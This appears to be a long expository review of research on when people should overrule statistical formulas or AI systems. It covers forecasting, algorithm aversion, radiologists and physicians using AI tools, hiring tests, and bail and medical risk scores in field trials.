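Experts' sales forecasts tend to be biased, so it is surprising that averaging them with a model's forecasts works. To study why, *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* (2011) splits an expert's forecast into a bootstrapping equation and a part that comes from unobserved intuition. Suppose a model is right on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 20 units. The expert's errors have the same standard deviation, but the expert's forecasts are 10 units too high on average. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.2, the mean squared error is 400 for the model, 500 for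 the expert and 265 for the average of the two forecasts, because averaging halves the bias and many of the remaining errors cancel.

Adding expert knowledge to a formula does not always help. *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?* (2013) tested whether adding experts' past knowledge as variables improved sales models for individual products. Across a large database and several kinds of model, the average result was negative. This is direct evidence against including a judge's opinion in the formula, though an average over many experts and products can hide a few cases in which the expert's knowledge is worth adding.

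A fixed rule for combining human judgment with machine-learning systems can give people more weight in some cases than in others. Alur and colleagues' method does this by finding groups of patients whom the available algorithms cannot tell apart. They also found that human judgment added a lot of predictive value when several models agreed, although a hospital is more likely to ask for a second opinion when its models conflict. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and doctors who examine the patient in person may have other evidence.

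### People who know what the formula recommends

In 1968 Goldberg taught experts a simple rule for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis in personality profiles. The rule was right about 70 per cent of the time. The experts could accept its prediction when it seemed right and correct it when it did not, but their judgments were still less accurate than the rule.

Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen repeated the design in 1986 with baseball. They asked people to pick the winners of the National League's Most Valuable Player award between 1940 and 1961. They told them, correctly, that in 70 per cent of cases the winner among candidates who were not pitchers was the one whose team finished higher. Anyone who always applied this rule would have made 14 correct choices. People who knew little about baseball averaged fewer than 14, and people who knew a lot did worse, even though some of them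 may have remembered who won. The experts reported using the rule less often.

Dawes and colleagues cite these studies as evidence that clinicians cannot improve a formula by adjusting it, but add that researchers had tried this in few contexts. Both experiments show that people abandon a good rule too readily. But neither gave the judges private information about the case, so the experiments provide much less evidence about what would happen if the judge had noticed a broken leg.

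Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey later studied why people abandon good rules. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), participants chose whether to stake a bonus on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's, for example about how well applicants would do in a business school. Before choosing, some saw the model's forecasts and how accurate they were, some made forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. They apparently forgave a person's mistakes more easily than the model's.

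In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers tested a remedy. Participants estimated high-school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. They could use their own estimates or a model's, and they knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who would have to accept the model's estimates unchanged, 32 per cent chose it, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles. In a further experiment, about 70 per cent chose the model whether they could adjust its estimates by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, compared with 47 per cent of those who could not change them.

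Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, but this does not show that their adjustments were good. An adjustment reduces an error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the error. With a limit of 2 percentiles and a typical error of 17.5, adjustments could not change accuracy much either way. People gained mainly by using the model. An organisation whose staff would otherwise ignore a formula can therefore let them make small adjustments with little loss of accuracy. An organisation that can simply apply the formula has less reason to allow them.

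### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports differences in performance in units of standard deviation.

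People with an AI system did better than people without one, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the people or the AI system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A hospital could therefore truthfully report that an AI system had improved its doctors' decisions, even if the system alone would have done better.

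Two of the experiments show that people and an AI system together can be less or more accurate than the better of the two alone. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI system with 73 per cent and the two together with 69 per cent. If people had overridden the system in 20 of every 100 cases, they would have been wrong to do so in 12 of them. In the other, people classified photographs of birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI system with 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. People who are good at a task seem to be better at recognising when an AI system has got it wrong.

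The full collection follows the same pattern. When people alone did better than the AI system alone, the combination outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI system did better, the combination underperformed it by 0.54. In decision tasks, such as diagnosis, combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In tasks where people created something, such as writing, they did slightly better on average, but the difference was compatible with zero.

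Comparing a combination with the better partner is a harsh test. When the two partners have similar scores, researchers learn which is higher only after the experiment, and the higher score is probably due partly to luck. Some combinations would therefore score below the better partner even if they were really no worse than either. But luck is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation in the experiments where the AI system was clearly ahead.

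In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person received the AI system's output and then made the final decision. The results are therefore evidence about giving people the final decision, and they provide very little evidence about fixed averages. Readers who cite the meta-analysis against combining human and machine judgment in general are claiming too much.

### Radiologists with an AI system

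Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz ran an experiment that shows how the potential gain from combining human and machine judgment is lost. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 180 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. In the four arms, they saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI system did not use the clinical history.

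The clinical history made the radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. The AI predictions did not, on average, although the system was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions made diagnoses more accurate when the system was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

The researchers compared each radiologist's probabilities with those calculated using Bayes' rule. They found that radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions, and wrongly treated the two as though they came from separate evidence.

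The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a disease is as likely as not, and an X-ray shifts the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of disease. An AI system reads the same X-ray and also arrives at odds of 4 to 1. If the two opinions rested on separate evidence, the radiologist could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. But if both rest on the same shadow in the X-ray, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and multiplying them would make the radiologist overconfident.

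A formula that combined the two opinions could be fitted to past cases to account for how much they overlap. Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI system, and only rarely to a radiologist who has seen the system's prediction. Dawes's department divided its applicants similarly, but the committee kept all the cases in which it had a real choice to make.

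### Physicians with language models

Later trials used chatbots instead of image classifiers. A chatbot used this way is closer to a judge than to a formula, so these trials in effect combine two judges. They are still relevant to what happens when a person can overrule a machine that may be more accurate.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. Graders awarded points for the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not use it.

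More recent trials have found better results for the combination. *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), from the same group, tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so in this trial letting physicians make the final decision lowered accuracy little, if at all, and did not measurably raise it.

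*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), by Selin Everett and colleagues, used a different procedure, in which seventy clinicians and a customised version of GPT each assessed the case separately. Some clinicians saw the system's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. The system then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed, and the clinician gave a final answer.

| Arm | Average accuracy |
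|---|---|
| Clinicians with traditional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then the AI opinion | 82% |
| AI opinion first, then the clinician | 85% |
| AI system alone | 90% |

Both collaborative arms did significantly better than the clinicians with traditional resources. Neither differed significantly from the other or from the AI system alone, so the trial does not show whether the clinicians' involvement lowered the score by a few points. If it did, the order in the table is what one would expect, because clinicians who have already committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

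Recording the clinician's opinion first has another advantage, which accuracy in a single trial does not measure. The hospital gets two independent opinions for each case, which it would not have if the clinician saw the machine's answer first. It can later compare both with the outcome and work out how well a fixed mix of the two would have done.

Deferring to a machine lowers accuracy when the machine is wrong. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. All the physicians were free to ignore the advice, so the experiment shows that giving a person the final say does not fully protect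 against a machine's errors. The size of the drop does not carry over to hospitals, because the planted errors were more common and perhaps more convincing than those a hospital would meet in practice.

People without medical training seem to benefit even less from an accurate model. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Working alone from the full descriptions, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details and did not always take up the model's correct suggestions. Testing the models alone would not reveal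 these problems, because they arose in the conversations.

Newer models now outperform those used in these trials. People gain more by deferring to a more accurate model, so the present situation may be closer to the large unused advantage found in 2024 than to the near-tie found in 2025. This is a guess, because people may also have learned to trust the models more.

### Input or veto

According to the older literature, a judge's opinion should be more useful as an input to a formula than as a veto over it. The ideal experiment would use the same judges and cases to compare a formula that includes the judge's opinion with a judge who sees the formula's output and then decides. Most studies test only one of these arrangements, so the evidence for the prediction comes largely from comparisons between different experiments.

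These comparisons mostly favour using human judgment as an input to a formula. Sawyer's best results came from rules that used people's observations, and in Blattberg and Hoch's study, managers' judgments improved every forecast when a rule combined them with the model's. Judges who saw the formula's answer, from Goldberg's experts to the people checking hotel reviews, often made it worse. Hardy and colleagues found the same in their temperature experiment for cities where the formula was already good. Agarwal's study of radiologists comes closest to a direct test, because the researchers could compare how each radiologist used the AI prediction with the best possible use of the same information. Much of the potential gain was lost when the radiologists combined the information themselves.

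Yet a fixed mix cannot give the judge all the weight in the rare case where that is right. Suppose the formula gives Meehl's professor a 0.84 chance of going to the cinema, and a colleague who has seen his hip cast puts it at 0.02. An equal average is 0.43, which is far too high. The company could ask judges how sure they are and weight their estimates accordingly, but it would first need enough past cases to learn whether judges are more accurate when they are surer.

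The evidence from economic forecasting fits the prediction least well. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models by hand with three models that ran without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate. The article also made a fairer comparison, between adjusted forecasts and the unadjusted output of the same models, and found that adjustment improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions. These results contradict the claim that people who adjust a formula generally make it less accurate. However, they come from the records of working forecasters, not a controlled experiment, and they do not show whether averaging would have been more accurate still.

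Two differences between macroeconomic forecasters and Goldberg's experts may explain this. The forecasters learn within months how wrong they were, and they often know about a tax change or a strike that the model's equations leave out. Similarly, the people who improved on the AI system in the bird experiment were better than it to begin with. A veto seems to help when the person holding it knows something the formula lacks or is the better judge. A hospital can check both from its own records before it decides who gets a veto.

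## Field records and trials of people overruling algorithms

A hospital or court deciding whether its staff should keep the power to overrule an algorithm can look at what happened when they used it. Field records have an advantage over most laboratory experiments because the decisions had real consequences and the people who made them often had information that the formula did not use. But the decision usually determines which people's outcomes can be observed. A court learns whether defendants commit crimes while awaiting trial only if it releases them, and a firm learns how long applicants stay in a job only if it hires them.

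### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a court judge decides which of 1,000 defendants to release before trial, and releases 800. A formula would also have released 800, including 700 of the same people. Of those 700, 70 fail, meaning that they miss a court date or are arrested again. The judge also releases 100 people whom the formula would have jailed, and 15 of them fail. The judge's failure rate is therefore 85 out of 800, or 10.6 per cent.

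The formula's failure rate depends on another 100 people, whom the formula would have released but the court judge jailed. An analyst might assume that 15 per cent of them would have failed, the same share as among released defendants with the same scores. The formula and the court judge would then be tied. But if the court judge jailed these people because their files described recent threats, perhaps 30 of them would have failed. The formula's true rate would then be 12.5 per cent, and the analyst's assumption would have biased the comparison in the formula's favour. If the court judge had instead reacted to something misleading, and only five would have failed, the formula's true rate would be 9.4 per cent, and the assumption would have biased the comparison in the court judge's favour.

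When cases are assigned to court judges at random, each judge gets roughly the same mix of defendants, so researchers can use the releases of lenient court judges to estimate what would have happened to people whom strict ones jailed. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, court judges who release 80 per cent see 11 per cent of those released fail, and court judges who release 90 per cent see 12 per cent fail. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an estimated failure rate of 13 per cent for all defendants with low scores, including those in jail. The trend may not stay straight, but this matters less if some court judges already release nearly everyone.

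A court can also randomise which cases come with advice. Suppose a judge sees the formula's recommendation in 1,000 cases chosen at random but not in another 1,000. Without the advice, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 140 commit a new crime and 560 do not. With it, the judge releases 690, of whom 125 commit a new crime and 565 do not. That is 15 fewer mistaken releases. Chance aside, both groups contain the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released, so releasing five more of them means jailing five fewer unnecessarily. The advice therefore prevented 20 mistakes, even though nobody knows how many people the judge jailed unnecessarily in either group.

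### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced the same kind of test for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. A formula fitted to the performance of earlier workers then rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but still let them hire whomever they preferred.

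The main outcome was how long workers stayed. Turnover was a serious problem for the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare locations that had it with those that did not yet. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer.

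To measure how often managers overruled the test, they counted one exception per hire for every unhired candidate with a better colour, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose six green and four yellow candidates apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Four greens remain unhired, so the yellow hire counts as four exceptions. The maximum is 18, from hiring three yellows, so the exception rate is 4/18, or 22 per cent. The average rate in the study was also 22 per cent.

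Among the 445 managers in Hoffman and colleagues' data, an exception rate one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, went with job tenures about 6 per cent shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful. The test also lengthened tenures less where managers overruled it more often, by about 26 per cent at a location with an average exception rate but only about 9 per cent at one a standard deviation above the average.

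The firms did not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow candidate after every green had turned the job down appears to have overruled the test. The result still held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at applicant groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely to happen.

Hoffman and colleagues also found a partial way around the missing outcomes, because the same firm hired some of the passed-over candidates in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed roughly 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 per cent longer, but that estimate was too imprecise to mean much. People who are still available a month later may have fewer other options and so be less likely to leave, which would exaggerate the difference. The researchers checked whether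 candidates who waited longer were better workers and found no such relation.

There was no sign in the data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of the hires, that the managers' exceptions brought in more productive workers to make up for their shorter tenure. These results make it unlikely that the exceptions helped the firms on average, but they don't show that every exception was a mistake, or that the same would be true of skilled jobs. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors.

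### Court judges who overrule a risk score

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning system to predict crime by defendants awaiting trial. They concluded that replacing judges with it could greatly benefit society. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2024), Feng, Hong and colleagues caution that such comparisons don't prove algorithms have better information, because people also differ in how strict they are.

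Suppose one court judge jails 10 per cent of the defendants who would have behaved well and 40 per cent of those who would not. A stricter one jails 50 per cent and 80 per cent. An algorithm could match either of them exactly by changing its cut-off, so neither has worse information than the algorithm. On average, the two judges jail 30 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. With an intermediate cut-off, the algorithm might jail 30 per cent and 66 per cent. It would then look better than the average court judge only because the two judges apply different standards, although it is no better than either of them.

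*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoided this problem by comparing each court judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, an approach that builds on work by Kleinberg and others. A judge who is more lenient than the recommendations but ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does then has the same failure rate as the algorithm. The two rates can differ only if the judge ranks defendants differently.

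Their data cover 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and earlier arrests. It recommended jail for the riskiest 16 per cent of defendants and release for the rest. The 62 court judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to jail and 12 per cent of those to release, or 18 per cent overall. They usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless and any concerns that a pretrial officer had noted.

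Court judges worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge got which case. Angelova and colleagues used the differences in leniency between judges to estimate how people in jail would have behaved if released. Without this estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on what one assumes about the people in jail.

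Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of the court judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 percentage points). Overrides raised the failure rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. They calculated that automatic decisions at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year. The result was similar when they counted only violent crimes or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

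They also estimated that 69 per cent of the court judges did worse than someone who released defendants at random. Among released defendants, 15.9 per cent failed, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the court had released everybody. Since 83 per cent of defendants went free, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of those in jail would have failed, which would mean the court judges were jailing safer people than they released. This finding is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The standard error is 14 points for the 69 per cent and 1 point for the 14.7 per cent, so the people in jail may have been somewhat riskier than those released.

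The remaining 10 per cent of court judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. To check whether this was luck, Angelova and colleagues compared each court judge's earlier and later cases, the kind of comparison over time that Meehl had wanted. Performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for statistical noise. The differences between court judges therefore partly persist, but the estimates are too imprecise to identify the best individuals reliably.

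The researchers divided all 62 court judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group. Angelova and colleagues then predicted each group's release decisions from the facts that the algorithm used, which in effect gave them a model of the judges in that group. The low-skill court judges did worse than their model, as judges in bootstrapping studies usually do. The high-skill court judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they had useful information beyond those facts.

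Other evidence fits this explanation. The low-skill group gave too much weight to weak cues, such as an address in another state. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release was accused of a serious violent crime. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill group emphasised mental health, drug use and financial resources. But the grouping was rough. A court judge counted as high-skill unless the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was at least 90 per cent, so the group probably includes some who did worse. Its members also qualified partly because of good results in the same cases, which makes them look better against any model.

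### Doctors in a Chinese health programme

Angelova and colleagues cite medical evidence for and against overrides. One study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from treatment guidelines. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

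Feng and colleagues asked which individual doctors an algorithm should replace. China offers free health checks to couples who plan to have a child, and doctors use the results to predict whether a pregnancy is likely to go wrong. The data include each doctor's prediction and the eventual outcome. The outcome can be recorded whether or not the doctor gave a warning, so missing outcomes are a smaller problem here than in bail cases. They may still be a problem, because a couple who receive a warning might get treatment that prevents a bad outcome.

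The doctors applied very different standards. Some classified almost every couple as high-risk and others almost none. On average they gave false alarms for about 24 per cent of normal pregnancies, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Averaging the doctors' results would make them look worse than they are, as with the two court judges in the example.

Feng and colleagues therefore compared each doctor separately with a machine-learning system trained on about 150,000 cases. The system's cut-off determines what share of abnormal births it catches and what share of normal births it wrongly flags. A doctor was a candidate for replacement if some cut-off would catch more abnormal births than the doctor did without causing more false alarms. The median doctor had only about 400 cases, so a low score could have been bad luck, and they replaced a doctor only when the evidence against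 the doctor passed a 95 per cent threshold.

By this standard the system outperformed 46.1 per cent of the doctors. Feng and colleagues then tested an arrangement in which the system made predictions in place of those doctors, while the others continued to make their own. They tested it on cases that they had not used to choose whom to replace. The arrangement raised the share of abnormal births caught by 46.6 per cent and reduced the false alarm rate by 10.1 per cent.

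The other 53.9 per cent of doctors were not necessarily better than the system, because many of them may have had too few cases to tell. The system was not especially accurate. Given a random abnormal birth and a random normal one, it would assign the abnormal one the higher risk about 68 per cent of the time. The doctors were at a disadvantage because, like the pathologists in the study of Hodgkin's disease, they did not usually learn how their cases turned out. Doctors who had worked only in township clinics were more likely to be replaced (51.2 per cent) than those who had worked only in county hospitals (39.8 per cent).

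Feng and colleagues also tried choosing between the doctor and the system case by case, but this did no better than replacing individual doctors in all their cases. Their method assumes that each doctor applies the same standard to every patient, so a doctor who is deliberately more cautious with some couples than with others could look less accurate than they are.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

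The studies so far had to rely on naturally occurring differences. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's advice. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge either imposes cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free, or accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In about half of the cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, a point score based on age and criminal history that a fixed rule converts into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

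The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, but did not significantly change the number of mistakes, either unnecessary cash bail or signature bonds for people who were then arrested again.

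No group of defendants had their bail decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have performed. The range is narrow if the score is harsher than the judge, because when the score recommends cash bail and the judge accepts a signature bond, the defendant goes free and it becomes clear whether cash bail was necessary. The outcome is missing only when the score is more lenient than the judge. When the two disagreed in Dane County, the score was usually harsher.

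Following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the court judge imposed, with no clear difference in how many released people then committed a crime. If an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime, the data favour the judge. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is better across defendants as a whole, and they didn't favour the score at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

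Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, an older open language model, and asked it to decide each case. It too imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the court judge, with no clear difference in the other kind of error. A newer model might choose a better cut-off, but by Recht's derivation, no model can predict better from these few facts than the best formula based on them. To do much better, a newer model would need more information.

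The researchers then looked for the cases in which the court judge should see the score. They found it worth showing only for defendants with high scores and a warning about violent crime. Even this best policy would have reduced the share of mistaken decisions by only about one percentage point.

These results come from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results. Only one court judge took part. The type of bail also does not fully determine who is jailed, since some defendants given cash bail pay and go home, while some given signature bonds stay in custody for other reasons.

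### Why the two bail studies disagree

Most court judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, while the Dane County judge did better than a score in at least one respect. The Dane County judge may resemble the best 10 per cent of judges in the city study. The two algorithms also differ, and the city had developed its own using data on local defendants.

The more important difference between the studies is how the cut-off was set. Angelova and colleagues chose a cut-off at which the algorithm released as many people as each court judge did, which tests how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested recommendations based on a cut-off that somebody else had chosen. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend cash bail far too often if its cut-off is badly chosen. The choice of cut-off mattered in a similar way for Burgess's parole score.

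The Dane County result therefore conflicts less with the older comparisons than it seems to. Those comparisons mostly measured predictions, whereas the trial shows that a court could make worse decisions by adopting a formula's recommendations unchanged. Like Goldberg's experiment and the baseball one, the trial found no sign that a person who can overrule a formula does better than either would alone. The results from the mid-Atlantic city are closer still to those experiments, because overrides there usually made decisions worse. They also provide evidence that a few people can consistently do better than the formula.

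### What an override rate leaves out

Organisations can easily count how often their staff overrule an algorithm, but a high rate is not necessarily a sign of either stubbornness or expertise. In the mid-Atlantic city, court judges who did better than the algorithm and those who did worse overrode it at similar rates. A court that disciplined everyone with a high rate would have punished both groups about equally.

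An override may also reflect a preference rather than a different prediction. A court judge might accept every score as correct but be willing to release people with somewhat higher scores than the recommendation allows. All of this judge's overrides would be lenient, and none would reflect disagreement about how dangerous anyone is. In Hoffman and colleagues' data, some apparent overrides may not have been choices, because the better candidate had already declined the job.

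A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. The Dane County judge agreed with the score in nearly 70 per cent of cases without seeing it, so most of the agreement after seeing it was not a response to the advice. People may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, with hardly any change in the failure rate, and soon afterwards they went back to their usual practice.

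Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which court judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. She thinks the recommendation may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime. Judges would then override the algorithm less often even if they had learned nothing about the defendant.

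To judge overrides, an organisation must compare them with what would have happened without them. It should record the person's opinion before they see the recommendation, the recommendation, the reason for any override and the outcome. When a decision prevents the outcome from being observed, the organisation also needs some source of random variation, such as the rotating shifts in the mid-Atlantic city.

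### How a trial changes responses to advice

Randomising advice across cases can bias the estimate of its effect. In Dane County, the court judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the usual analysis treats each case as separate, although the same person decides all of them. Someone who sees a score in every other case may ignore it to treat everyone consistently, or may learn which defendants get high scores and apply that knowledge to the cases without one. Either reaction would make the advice appear to have less effect than it would if the court always used it.

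Raji and Liu describe three ways the design could matter. People may respond more to advice that they see more often. They may respond less if the algorithm raises too many alarms, because they have limited time or jail space. And they may lose trust in the algorithm when they see it make mistakes.

These effects can bias a trial in opposite directions. Suppose a court judge starts to follow the score only after seeing it in more than 60 per cent of cases. A trial that shows it in half of cases will find no effect, and the court may abandon a score that would have changed many decisions. Suppose instead that the score marks 20 per cent of defendants as high-risk, but the judge can act on warnings in only 10 per cent of cases. If the trial again shows the score in half of cases, warnings will appear in 10 per cent of cases and the judge can act on all of them. When the court then shows the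 score in every case, the judge will have to ignore half of the warnings, so the benefit will be smaller than the trial suggested.

Raji and Liu take these mechanisms from psychology and economics and work out their consequences. They do not show that the judge in Dane County behaved in any of these ways, but reports from working systems make the concern plausible. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alarms for 18 per cent of all patients in hospital. Nurses and doctors who get that many unhelpful alarms may stop reacting to the useful ones. In another case, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for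 unemployed people, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

Other field trials have had better results, but they don't always show what people's discretion contributed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a programme in which advisers used data on students raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The programme changed the advising as well as the information, so the gain could have come from accurate predictions, the advisers' own judgment or the extra attention to students. An observational study of a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out of school found little or no benefit.

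A larger trial could measure some of these reactions by randomising at two levels. It would randomly assign each court judge or doctor to see advice in, say, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of cases, then choose those cases at random. If those who see advice more often also follow it more often, the organisation can estimate what would happen under full use. Such a trial needs many decision-makers, and the Dane County trial had only one.
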